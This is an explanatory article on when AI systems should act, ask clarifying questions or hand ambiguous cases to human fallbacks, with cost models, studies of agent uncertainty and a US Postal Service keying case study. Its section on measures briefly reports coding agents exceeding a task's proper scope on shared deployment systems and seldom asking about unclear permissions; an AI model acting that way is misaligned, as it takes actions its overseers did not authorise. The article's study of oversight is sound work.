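# Human fallbacks for AI systems facing ambiguous inputs, and how long they last

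## What a human fallback is and what is disputed

A human fallback is a person who takes over, decides or advises when an automated system does not settle a case itself. Some writers say "human backstop" instead. Examples include clerks who read the envelopes that a sorting machine rejects and remote workers who advise a driverless car at a confusing junction. A handover is the passing of a case, or of one decision within it, to a human fallback.

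The better-known phrase "human in the loop" is broader than "human fallback". The Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) listed three everyday meanings: a person who gives an AI assistant its instructions, a person who takes control at key moments such as entering payment details, and a person who reviews the finished work. Someone who only gives instructions is not a fallback. The article ended by suggesting that the industry's promise of humans in the loop could turn out to be "just a placeholder".

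Whether deployed AI systems will keep their human fallbacks is disputed. One view is that they will, because AI systems fail unpredictably on ambiguous inputs, which fit two or more readings that call for different actions and do not show which reading is right. The opposing view is that a capable system would not need the fallback, because before acting it will ask a clarifying question of someone who may have the missing information.

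There is some evidence for both claims. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and measured, among other things, whether a model's stated confidence separated its successes from its failures. This separation generally improved in recent models on customer-service tasks. On general assistant tasks it did not noticeably improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The researchers call a person who reviews an agent's output a "reliability backstop". They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

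*Trustworthy agents* describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's coding agent stops to ask on complex tasks more often than people stop it. These figures show that a developer can train a system to ask, but not how many of its questions were the right ones or how often it failed to ask when it should have.

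A clarifying question also goes to a person, so the two claims are easy to confuse. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists both responses to an uncertain input: the system can hand control to a human expert, or it can ask the user for more information and try again. A customer who answers a question supplies a fact and the system carries on, whereas a human fallback makes the decision or advises on it. One person can do both, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents which ask their users for approval blur the distinction between user and overseer. The second claim predicts the end of the separate fallback role, which is usually paid, but is compatible with people still answering questions about what they themselves want.

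### Ambiguous and difficult inputs

Suppose a parcel is addressed to "J. Smith, Park Road", and two people called J. Smith live in different houses on that road. The label is an ambiguous input because it is legible but could refer to either house. Another parcel has a full name, house number, street and postcode, but rain has smudged the ink. This is a difficult input, since the label contains the answer but the system cannot extract it.

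This distinction came up in postal services long before it came up in AI. Under the US Postal Service's *Domestic Mail Manual* (2026), staff mark mail "Illegible" if they cannot read the address, and "Insufficient Address" if it lacks, say, a number or street and they do not know the correct address.

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, give a formal version for systems that sort inputs into classes. Write P(c | x) for the probability that input x belongs to class c. The input is truly ambiguous if P(c | x) is above zero for more than one class. This probability belongs to the problem and not to any particular model, so it stays the same for a perfectly trained expert. (Taken literally, a one-in-a-million second reading would count, and an operator has to choose some practical cut-off. Readings that lead to the same action can be ignored: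 two J. Smiths who share a letterbox give the carrier no trouble.)

Under this definition, better recognition solves the problem of the smudged label but not that of the J. Smith label. For the smudged label, P is 1 for the right house, even if a weak reader spreads its guesses over five houses. A sharper camera or more training moves the reader's estimate towards 1. For the J. Smith label, with nothing else to go on, P is one half for each house. The best possible reader arrives at exactly that estimate and will still be wrong half the time, whichever house it picks. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, likewise argue that when a language model's uncertainty comes from what a user left out, it cannot be "trained away". Their example is the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out, which has different answers in different countries. They cite an earlier analysis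 that found ambiguities of this sort in 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google queries.

The boundary can shift. If the rain takes the house number off completely, the difficult label has become an ambiguous one.

Human judgement cannot resolve an ambiguous input if the person has no more information than the machine. Weiss and colleagues imagine a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an image shows an implant, which is rare in the training data, a human expert can recognise it and label the image correctly. If the image does not contain enough information to decide, the expert cannot decide either. The useful output is then a reliable probability, which the patient can use to decide whether to have further tests. Similarly, a clerk cannot resolve the J. Smith label by looking at it for longer, but can help by ringing the sender or by knowing the street.

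Systems also have trouble telling the two kinds of input apart. Weiss and colleagues tested 16 detectors, programs that flag inputs a neural network is likely to get wrong. The detectors that were best at flagging true ambiguity did worse on corrupted or unfamiliar images, and vice versa. The team also took the 300 images that a classifier was least sure about from a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits. They judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous, so high uncertainty mostly had some other cause. The numbers from these small image classifiers do not carry over to today's language models, but the need for two kinds of detector probably does. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the statistical terms "ambiguity rejection", for cases where the right label is itself unclear, and "novelty rejection", for cases where the system has seen little or no similar data.

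### Where the missing information lies

What can settle an ambiguous input depends on where the missing information is. There are four possibilities, and the dispute looks different in each.

Often the user has the missing information. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to produce daily sales figures and needs to know which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. The person who requested the figures can answer that. Similarly, USPS marks an incompletely addressed local letter "Returned for Better Address" and sends it back. The second claim is strongest in cases like these, provided the user is reachable and knows the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, treats what users can answer as a separate problem and notes that surplus questions take effort from users without improving the result.

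In other cases the information is out in the world, and further observation can find it. A carrier may remember which J. Smith gets parcels from this shop. USPS offers a directory service for certain mail with an insufficient address, including many parcels, so that staff look for the right address before they give up. Here a more capable system really does gain ground, because it can search records, take another picture or wait for a better view without troubling anyone. But it does not know beforehand whether there is anything to find. Wang and colleagues model this with two numbers: p, the probability that the answer is in the records at all, and α, the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

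q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

If p and α are both 1/2, the first search has a 1/4 chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 1/6 chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 1/10 chance. Each failure makes it more likely that the records never held the answer, until asking a person becomes the better choice. When that happens depends on how burdensome searching, asking and waiting are.

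Sometimes nobody has the information needed to resolve an ambiguous input. For example, a sender may have copied "J. Smith, Park Road" from an old list and have no idea which one it was. Kirchhof and colleagues note that what is missing from a request may be unknown to the user too. At a recovery center, USPS opens parcels it can neither deliver nor return and looks for a name and address inside, but that search can also fail. In such cases, the sender can't answer a clarifying question and a human fallback has no knowledge to add, so the decision has to follow a default rule that someone is accountable for.

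The last possibility is that no fact is missing and someone with authority has to choose. When two parties claim the right to the same mail and staff cannot determine whose claim is better, USPS marks it "In Dispute" and returns it to the sender by order of the chief field counsel. Reading the envelope more skilfully would not settle the dispute. AI agents face the same problem when permissions are unclear. For example, a person allowed to read a report may or may not be allowed to open the underlying records or change the source system. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incompletely specified tasks, agents complied less well when such limits were unclear, and they seldom asked about them. A clarifying question can work in these cases if it reaches someone entitled to decide. That person may be the user, or may be someone the organisation has to keep available for the purpose, in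 which case there is still a human fallback, even if it is called something else.

### Four forms of fallback

Human fallbacks also differ in what brings the person in. This matters most for silent errors, where a system takes a wrong action without a question or handover because it failed to detect its own uncertainty. For example, a parcel might go to the wrong J. Smith while the log records a delivery.

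In the most familiar form of human fallback, the system asks a person for help. In a design guide for AI products, Microsoft recommends that developers set a threshold of uncertainty at which the system falls back to another automated method, to the user or to support staff. It lists handing over too late as a common mistake. For automated vehicles, the British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote assistance as the "event-driven" provision of information or advice by a remote operator. According to the industry consortium AVSC (2023), a vehicle that meets circumstances beyond its design can request assistance, and a person elsewhere suggests what to do without driving the car. Because a person looks only when the system asks, this form cannot catch errors that the system doesn't flag.

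In a second form, people check samples of logs or finished cases at intervals. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls this asynchronous oversight. It catches some silent errors after the fact. Suppose one case in a thousand ends in a silent error and the operator checks 1% of a million cases. Reviewers would find about ten of the roughly 1,000 errors if they recognised every error in the sample. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but it does not help the people affected by the other 990 or so errors.

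Another kind of human fallback is a person the customer can demand, such as a supervisor, someone at a complaints desk, or a clerk who backs up the machine. This relies on the customer to notice the error. It works when the customer sees the result and knows what it should have been, as with a wrong charge on a bill. It fails when a present meant for J. Smith goes to a neighbour and J. Smith, who was not expecting it, never finds out.

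Only a person who watches continuously can stop a silent error before it takes effect. In the strictest version, the person approves every action. The usual objections, given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), are that monitoring depends on vigilance, which decays, and that approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, adds that fluent output also leads to rubber-stamping, which it calls ceremonial sign-off. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but it does show that users get little practice at refusing.

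Ambiguity makes the watcher's job even harder. Someone who sees only the label and the door the machine chose has no reason to object, because the choice fits the label. To catch the error, the watcher needs information the system lacks and must judge the case independently of the system's account of it.

### Measures

Five measures make it possible to compare cases as different as mail and cars:

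- request rate: the share of cases, or the number per mile or per trip, in which the system asks a human fallback for help;
- handling time: the working time a person spends on one request;
- response time: the time from the request to the answer, including any wait for a free person;
- silent errors, as a share of all cases;
- number of staff: how many people the operator employs in the role, or how many it has on duty at one moment.

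Response time can be much longer than handling time. In the model Wang and colleagues use, the person is available in each period with probability a. If a is one tenth, a lone question waits until the tenth period on average, even if answering it takes only seconds. The operator's wage bill depends on handling time, but a system that cannot stop and wait can rely on a human fallback only if the response time is short enough.

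Silent errors are the hardest to count because the system does not report them. Researchers can plant ambiguous cases and observe how the system responds. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) did this with vague instructions for running software services. On shared systems, such as those that control deployment and traffic, the rate at which agents exceeded the task's proper scope reached 60–77%.

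The same study shows that how often a model asks the user a question depends partly on the surrounding software. One model asked in 31.8% of runs inside its developer's own tool and in 10.5% inside another. In the second tool, when the model hesitated, it tended to do a dry run, a rehearsal that changes nothing, instead of asking anyone. The instructions were no clearer in that tool.

An operator can also lower the request rate deliberately. In the simplest design, the system accepts its top reading if it assigns that reading a probability of at least t, and otherwise hands the input to a person. Suppose it gives each of two houses a probability of 0.5 for the J. Smith parcel. With t at 0.9, the parcel goes to a clerk. With t at 0.4, it is sent without review and goes to the wrong house half the time, so the request rate falls even though the system has learned nothing. In the operator's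 records, these errors look the same as silent ones. A request rate therefore means little unless the error rate is also reported.

A service may need more staff even as its request rate falls. If it handles 10,000 cases a day and asks for human help in 5% of them, it makes 500 requests. If it then grows to 100,000 cases and the rate drops to 1%, requests double to 1,000 a day. The number of staff can also shrink while the request rate stays the same, because better screens cut the handling time or because the operator lets people wait longer. A service that promises an answer at any hour needs somebody on duty at all times, even if only one request comes in overnight. That takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs.

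## The choice between acting, asking and handing over

A system that receives an ambiguous input can act on the most likely reading, ask a clarifying question, or hand the case to a human fallback. The two sides disagree about which will usually be best once systems are more capable.

### Why fallbacks might last

The argument that human fallbacks will last has four premises:

1. However capable a deployed system becomes, it will keep meeting inputs that it gets wrong, ambiguous ones among them.
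2. Neither the system nor its operator can reliably tell in advance which inputs those are.
3. The mistakes cost more than paying people to stand by.
4. People handle those inputs better than the system does.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, defended something close to the first and third premises in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described progress in reliability as a "march of nines", in which getting from 90% to 99% takes as much work as getting to 90% did, and so does each further nine. Where failure can do serious harm, as in driving or in software that holds personal data, a product needs the later nines before it can be released. He also said that driverless cars have not really removed the person but "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", meaning remote-operation centres. He admitted that he did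 not know the specifics of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, so the remark is weak evidence about how much those remote workers do. For call centres, he expected AI to handle about 80% of the volume and pass the other 20% to people.

The march of nines is a reason to expect human fallbacks to last a long time, but not forever. Karpathy guessed that Tesla achieved two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, three more would take five to eight years, and each would cut failures to a tenth. Patel suggested that the next industries may move faster because general-purpose models already have much of the perception and common sense that self-driving teams had to build, but Karpathy doubted that they have enough of it.

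Karpathy was also talking about all kinds of failures, and many come from difficult inputs, where more work on the system does help. The first premise is more likely to hold for truly ambiguous inputs because, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), more training data cannot settle them.

If nobody can tell which inputs an AI system will mishandle, the system cannot pick out those inputs and hand them over to a person. Unpredictable failure is therefore a good reason to keep people who watch every action or check samples, but it gives little reason to expect a lasting role for people who step in only when the system calls them.

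### Why questions might replace them

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. An ambiguous input lacks information that somebody has.
2. A capable system notices that the information is missing.
3. The user has it, can be reached in time and answers correctly.
4. Given the answer, the system finishes the case as well as staff would.

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan write that every request leaves things unsaid, and that a competent person either guesses right from context or "knows to ask for clarification". They propose measuring how far AI agents fall short of that, but warn that an agent could get a perfect score by overwhelming the user with questions and never doing the job.

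Among developers, Anthropic comes closest to accepting the argument. It trains its own models to ask and encourages other developers to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its coding agent's success rate on the hardest tasks set by its staff doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Both changes would be expected if the argument is right, though the staff may also have learned to write clearer requests. Anthropic presents the agent's own decisions to stop as a complement to permission systems and human oversight, and does not conclude that other people become unnecessary.

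Training can make a model's questions more useful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for questions whose answers raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. They tested it as a helper to an agent doing simulated retail and airline tasks. Without a helper, the agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks. The untrained helper asked an average of 4.2 questions per task, and success fell to 14.9%. The trained helper asked 1.3, and success rose to 17.8%. Most tasks still failed, so missing details from the user were probably not the main obstacle.

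*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) presents a theoretical model of an agent that learns from its human fallback until it rarely needs one. The agent can query a mentor, who shows what they would do with the current input. The goal is for the agent to eventually avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while its query rate goes to zero. But the rate can go to zero without the queries ever stopping, in which case a mentor must remain available. For example, if the number of queries is the square root of the number of steps, the agent asks 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million, so the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

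### What each choice costs

A simple rule can compare the three choices. Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is right, and L the loss if the system acts wrongly. The expected costs are then:

- acting: (1 − p)L;
- asking: the price of the question, plus L times the probability of error that remains after the answer;
- handing over: the price of the handover, plus L times the probability of error that remains after the person has dealt with the case.

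Suppose the system has a probability p of 0.9 of being right if it acts, and an error causes a loss L of 100. Acting then has an expected loss of 10. Asking has a fixed loss of 2 and leaves a 3% chance of error, for an expected total of 5. Handing over has a fixed loss of 6 and leaves a 1% chance of error, for an expected total of 7. The system should ask, because asking has the lowest expected loss.

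If nobody can answer in time, asking leaves the chance of error at 10% and has an expected loss of 12, so handing over is the best choice, with an expected loss of 7. Asking is now worse even than acting straight away, because the question adds to the loss without making an error less likely.

The stakes matter as much as the probabilities. With the first set of prices and error rates, and p still at 0.9, the costs change with L as follows:

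| Loss from a wrong action | Acting | Asking | Handing over | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 6.1 | acting |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 7 | asking |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 16 | handing over |

Asking becomes better than acting once L passes about 29, and handover becomes better than asking once L passes 200. Staff are therefore still needed when L is above 200, even if a user is always available and usually right, provided that staff leave fewer errors. If users made fewer mistakes than staff, as they may about their own wishes, asking would be better than handover in these cases.

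*CAPTURE* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users' preferences, models the cost of asking in the same way, as a fixed amount plus the chance that the answer is wrong. Its theorem concerns what is possible, and the paper offers no evidence on how accurate real answers are. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) assumes that a person's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. In that study, a robot should ask about a failed task only if the probability that its own diagnosis is right is below a threshold, which is 0.82 when asking costs 1, 0.59 when it costs 3 and 0.24 when it costs 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask.

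The burden of a question also depends on what else the person and the system are doing. Wang and colleagues assign separate penalties to interrupting the person, the time spent answering and the delay to the task. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because waiting sets it back less. If several agents share one person, the best order for answering depends on all the waiting questions. In simulated cases, a policy that took this into account reduced the total penalty by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The same kind of scheduling could make staff cheaper too, so it does not clearly favour either side.

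How confident a system should be before it acts depends on how serious a mistake would be. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, assigns penalties to the mistakes of a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary question about a clear instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one. If the instruction could only be clear or ambiguous, the robot should act when the probability that it is clear exceeds 5/6. If it could only be clear or unsafe, the threshold rises to 18/19. Derner calculates these thresholds outside the language model, and cites earlier findings that telling a model the penalties for errors often barely changes how readily it abstains. On household instructions, this method had an average penalty of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57–0.83 for the alternatives, which included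 stating the penalties in the model's prompt.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule for handing over is older than modern AI. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned a penalty to each possible outcome when a machine reads a printed character, and looked for the design with the lowest expected penalty. The machine could also decline to name a character, which statisticians now call the reject option.

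*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) restates Chow's rule. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of λ, the system should reject whenever the probability of its best answer is below 1 − λ. In the example above, the loss is 7 for a handover and 100 for a wrong action, so λ is 0.07. If handover is the only alternative to acting, the system should hand over whenever p is below 0.93.

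Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the error rate of such a system can be calculated from how its rejection rate changes with the threshold. If an operator lowers the threshold from 0.93 to 0.92, each newly accepted case has a 7–8% chance of being wrong, so 1,000 fewer handovers mean 70 to 80 more errors. In principle, an operator could estimate silent errors from rejection rates without checking any cases, but only if the system's probabilities are correct.

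Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, regardless of who receives the case and whether that person can help. Learning to defer, which Lin and colleagues trace to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, also accounts for the expert's accuracy. The system hands over a case only when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for consulting them.

Suppose that L is 100 for the parcels in the previous section, and that the machine's reading of the smudged label is 85% likely to be right. Acting on that reading has an expected cost of 15, while handing the label to a clerk who is right 99% of the time has an expected cost of 7, so the machine should hand it over. For the J. Smith label, the machine gives each house a probability of one half, so acting has an expected cost of 50. A clerk with no further information is also wrong half the time, which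 makes the expected cost of handing over 56. The machine should therefore keep the J. Smith label unless the clerk can ring the sender, even though it is more likely to be right about the smudged one. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to expect a lasting human role.

Asking entered this line of work through the design of software assistants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 Microsoft Research paper by Horvitz, used a scheduling assistant called LookOut as its main example. Derner credits the paper with thresholds, based on expected benefit, for when a system should act, ask or do nothing.

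For an agent that takes many steps, the timing of a handover also matters. Lin and colleagues note that human intervention can save the most before the agent does something irreversible. A single threshold on the risk of failure can't separate a task that needs only a quick question from one that can no longer be rescued, because the two can be equally likely to fail.

### When the system is overconfident

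These calculations assume that the system's estimate of p is right. If it assigns 0.99 to a reading whose true probability is 0.8, it calculates an expected loss of 1 for acting, 5 for asking and 7 for handing over, so it acts. The true expected loss from acting is 20. Neither the user nor the staff are consulted, so how well they would have answered makes no difference. Clarifying questions and handovers on request both depend on the system detecting its uncertainty.

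*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, so that a digit classifier that is overconfident about sevens can have a higher threshold for sevens. This helps if the operator knows where the system is overconfident, which is harder to know with language-model agents. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

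Part of the trouble may be that a single uncertainty score covers two kinds of doubt. An agent told to buy a shirt may be uncertain because 50 shirts look alike, or because the user never gave a size. Only the second is a reason to ask the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models report the two separately and ask when doubt about the request passed a threshold. This improved their choice of when to ask on shopping tasks for all five models tested, and on household tasks for four of the five. Matsnev also notes that agents tend to be systematically overconfident, which limits any method that relies on their own reports.

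An underconfident system asks when it should act. If the true probability is 0.99 and the system estimates 0.8, it asks and incurs a loss of 5, when acting would have incurred a loss of 1. Staff receive many requests that need no help, and correcting the estimates is enough to cut the request rate.

An operator can also require a handover however confident the system is, such as by sending every payment above a certain sum to a person. Lin and colleagues describe a related technique, capability gating, which grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible actions according to their risk. They suggest that a coarse but reliable rule may limit the worst harm when confidence estimates are inaccurate.

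Such rules are hard to justify when the stakes are modest. Suppose the system reports 0.99 confidence in every case, but the true figure is 0.8 in some of them. With L at 100, sending everything to a person is worthwhile only if those overconfident cases make up more than about 32% of the total. With L at 1,000, the threshold falls to about 3%. Overconfidence is therefore a good reason for keeping a compulsory fallback in high-stakes work, but a weak one elsewhere.

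### Questions put to staff

Asking and handing over can overlap. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by whether the agent keeps control of the decision. If a driverless car asks a remote worker whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus with its lights flashing, but makes the decision itself, it is asking a clarifying question by that test. The worker is still a human fallback, and the operator has to pay for one to be available.

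KnowNo, a robot planning method described by Derner and by Lin and colleagues, works similarly. It keeps a set of all the actions that remain plausible and asks for help if the set contains more than one. A robot in a kitchen could get that help from the kitchen's owner or from an employee watching 20 kitchens from an office. The algorithm would be the same either way, but only the second arrangement creates a job.

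The future of the paid role therefore depends less on whether systems ask than on who can answer. If the system doesn't know what the user wants, it should ask the user. Staff would have to ask the same question, so the customer would pay for both the handover and the question. At the prices used earlier, handing over costs 11 (6 for the handover, 2 for the question and 3 for the remaining error), while having the system ask costs 5.

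The case for asking the user is weaker when the user does not know the answer. A passenger may be asleep, and a customer may not know which of two internal account codes applies. A wrong guess from the customer can do more harm than no answer, because the system will act on it. It can be better to ask staff who know the road layout or the account codes, even if that costs three times as much.

Anthropic's breakdown of why its coding agent stops gives a rough idea of how often a case needs someone with authority. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, needed credentials or access in 12%, and sought approval before acting in 11%. These shares are approximate because Anthropic used Claude to categorize the stops. A developer working alone can deal with all of them. In a large company, the credentials and approval may have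 to come from somebody else, so almost a quarter of the stops could need a person other than the user, however well the agent words its question.

### Handing over to another model

A system can also pass an unclear case to a stronger model, or to one with a different design. The same rule applies to this option, which costs very little but leaves whatever errors the second model makes. For difficult inputs, it may be the most serious threat to human fallbacks, because nobody needs to ask the sender or pay a clerk if a better model can read the smudged label.

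One limit of voting among models is that they tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

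Choosing models from different developers as checkers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1–0.3 typically reported between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so better models will not necessarily be more independent checkers. These studies cover older models and mostly questions with a known answer, so the figures may differ for current agents.

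Shared errors can also make a service look as if it needs fewer people, because models that make the same mistakes disagree less often. Suppose each input has two possible readings, and two models each choose the wrong one in 10% of cases. The system acts when they agree and calls staff when they disagree. If their errors are independent, the system calls staff in 18% of cases and acts on a wrong reading in 1%. If the second model repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, the system calls staff in only 4% of cases but acts on a wrong reading in 8%.

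A second model also does not help with the J. Smith label unless it has access to records that the first model lacked, and it cannot supply authority that the organisation has not given it. An organisation could let a model approve refunds up to a certain sum without a person's involvement. The organisation would be deciding who has the authority to approve them, and the model's accuracy would be only one of its reasons.

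## Illegible addresses at the US Postal Service

Since 1991, the US Postal Service (USPS) has paid people to read addresses that its machines cannot, so early forecasts for this work can now be compared with what happened. The workers, called keyers, sit in remote encoding centers, which receive pictures of the mail, not the mail itself. USPS once had 55 of these centers, but only the one in Salt Lake City was still open in 2025.

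### From the envelope to the barcode

A sorting machine photographs the front of each letter and tries to match the address to a database. If it finds a match, it prints a barcode on the envelope, which later machines use to sort the letter without reading the address again. If it doesn't, it prints an identifying mark on the back, and the letter waits at the plant.

A second program then tried to read the picture before it went to a person. According to GAO's *Performing Remote Barcoding In-House Costs More Than Contracting Out* (1995), a report by Congress's audit office, this program used the same basic technology as the first but had more time for each address. USPS expected it to remove about a quarter of the keying.

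If the second program also fails, the picture appears on a keyer's screen. The keyer types only the missing parts of the address. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) describes the rules and shortcuts keyers use to keep keystrokes to a minimum. The plant's equipment then finds the letter by the mark on its back, adds the barcode and sends it on with the rest. In the 1990s some plants asked for only a partial barcode, which was quicker to type but made the letter cost more to sort later.

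The time a person spends on each image has changed little. GAO based its 1995 staffing estimate on 750 images an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. In 2022, The Postal Record, the letter carriers' union magazine, reported an average of 879 an hour, or 4.1 seconds each. The direct cost at USPS's own centers in 1994–95 was $28.18 per 1,000 images, or less than three cents each.

### Asking the sender

At that price, asking the sender to clarify an address could hardly be cheaper than having a keyer read it. The sender is gone, usually without having left a phone number or email address. A return address is optional and probably in the same handwriting. Even when it is legible, asking by post takes days and costs far more than four seconds of a keyer's time. In the previous section's worked example, asking was cheaper than handing over to a person, but here handing over is cheaper, however well a machine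 could word the question.

So the keyer decides without asking the sender. Slate's *The USPS Facility That Deciphers Your Illegible Handwriting* (2015) describes the job as making an educated guess, in ten seconds or less, at what the sender meant.

Returning a letter for a better address is the nearest thing USPS has to a clarifying question. The sender has to readdress the letter, and the recipient waits while it makes a second trip through the network. If the return address is also unusable, the item may go to the Mail Recovery Center in Atlanta. USPS had reported that the center returned 39% of packages to customers, but an audit by the Postal Service's inspector general put the true share below 1%, according to Bureaucracy Times' *USPS Said Its Lost-Mail Center Returned 39% of Packages* (2026). The center had received roughly 36 million packages in the audit period, four times the reported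 number, and a formula error dating from 2016 had inflated the results. Packages also end up there for reasons other than a bad address, so the audit doesn't measure how often illegible addresses lead to lost mail. It does suggest that a few seconds of keying can prevent an expensive and often permanent loss.

Barbara Batin, the manager of the Salt Lake City center, told The Postal Record that representatives of Canada's postal service visited to learn the method, then decided to require customers to print their addresses instead. She doubted that USPS would do the same, because its customers value handwritten letters.

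### Forecasts of closure

In 1991 USPS expected character readers to improve until they could read this mail and keying could be phased out, but it set no date for this. That expectation was one of its three reasons for giving the work to contractors instead of its own employees.

By 1995 USPS had changed its plans. In February, GAO's *Postal Service* (1995) reported that automation was taking longer and producing less than expected. In September, GAO wrote that USPS now anticipated more keying, with "no phase-out date". USPS planned up to 75 centers to handle the equivalent of 23 billion letters a year, which GAO estimated would take at least 17,000 operators.

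This second forecast proved wrong more quickly than the first. The number of centers stopped growing at 55, and by 1999 USPS was preparing to close nine of them because character readers had suddenly improved. Mayer reported that year in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* that the second-stage readers, which had sorted 2% of hand-addressed mail in 1997, were now sorting about 53%. USPS wanted to reach 80% by 2001.

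When the Salt Lake City center opened in 1994, The Salt Lake Tribune reported that it was expected to operate for ten years, until 2004. It was still running in 2025. For a typical center, though, ten years may have been a reasonable guess. Newser's *How the USPS Deals With Your Awful Penmanship* (2011) reported that only two centers, Salt Lake City and Wichita, were left in November 2011, so the other 53 had closed within about 17 years of the first center opening.

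When a center that had opened in 1994 was about to close, the broadcaster WRAL reported that all 55 centers were closing because machines could read virtually all addresses. The report is undated but probably predates November 2011, when only two centers remained. Of the 55, 54 did close. When the Wichita center closed in 2013, its manager said USPS had set up the centers knowing that technology would eventually make them unnecessary.

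The best forecast came from John Rapp, a USPS vice president, in 1999. He expected more closures but told Mayer that USPS might never be able to close all the centers, because computers might always fail to read some of the mail. Rapp gave no numbers, so his forecast would have been correct whether 20 centers survived or only one.

Optimism about the last center's staffing has not held up well either. In 2016 the Tribune reported in a headline that the center was looking to grow, and its manager said it was hiring. The center had more than 1,600 employees in 2015 and fewer than half as many by 2024. In July 2022 it had about 870 keyers and was recruiting 100 more, but less than two years later its staff was just over 730. The recruits may only have replaced people who left.

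### Fifty-five centers to one

Keyers processed 19 billion images in 1997, according to USPS's *Handwriting hackers*. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* put the Salt Lake City center's workload at about 2.3 million images a day in April 2024, when the center turned 30. In the most recent count, from July 2025, the center's operations manager, Ryan Bullock, told Postal Times (*Inside secretive USPS facility where workers sit in silence*) that it had processed about one billion pieces in the past year. That is about 95% below the 1997 figure, an average fall of about 10% a year.

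| Date | Centers | Staff | Images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | about 32,000 at the peak | 19 billion a year | USPS; The Postal Record |
| November 2011 | 2 | 1,900 | not given | Newser |
| 2015 | 1 | more than 1,600 | 2 billion a year | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 2022 | 1 | 800–870 | 1.2 billion a year | USPS; The Postal Record |
| April 2024 | 1 | more than 730 | 2.3 million a day | USPS |
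| July 2025 | 1 | not given | about 1 billion a year | Postal Times |

The 2024 figure works out to about 840 million images a year. The 2025 figure could mean the work has stopped shrinking, but it is a round number from an interview, so the difference may just be rounding.

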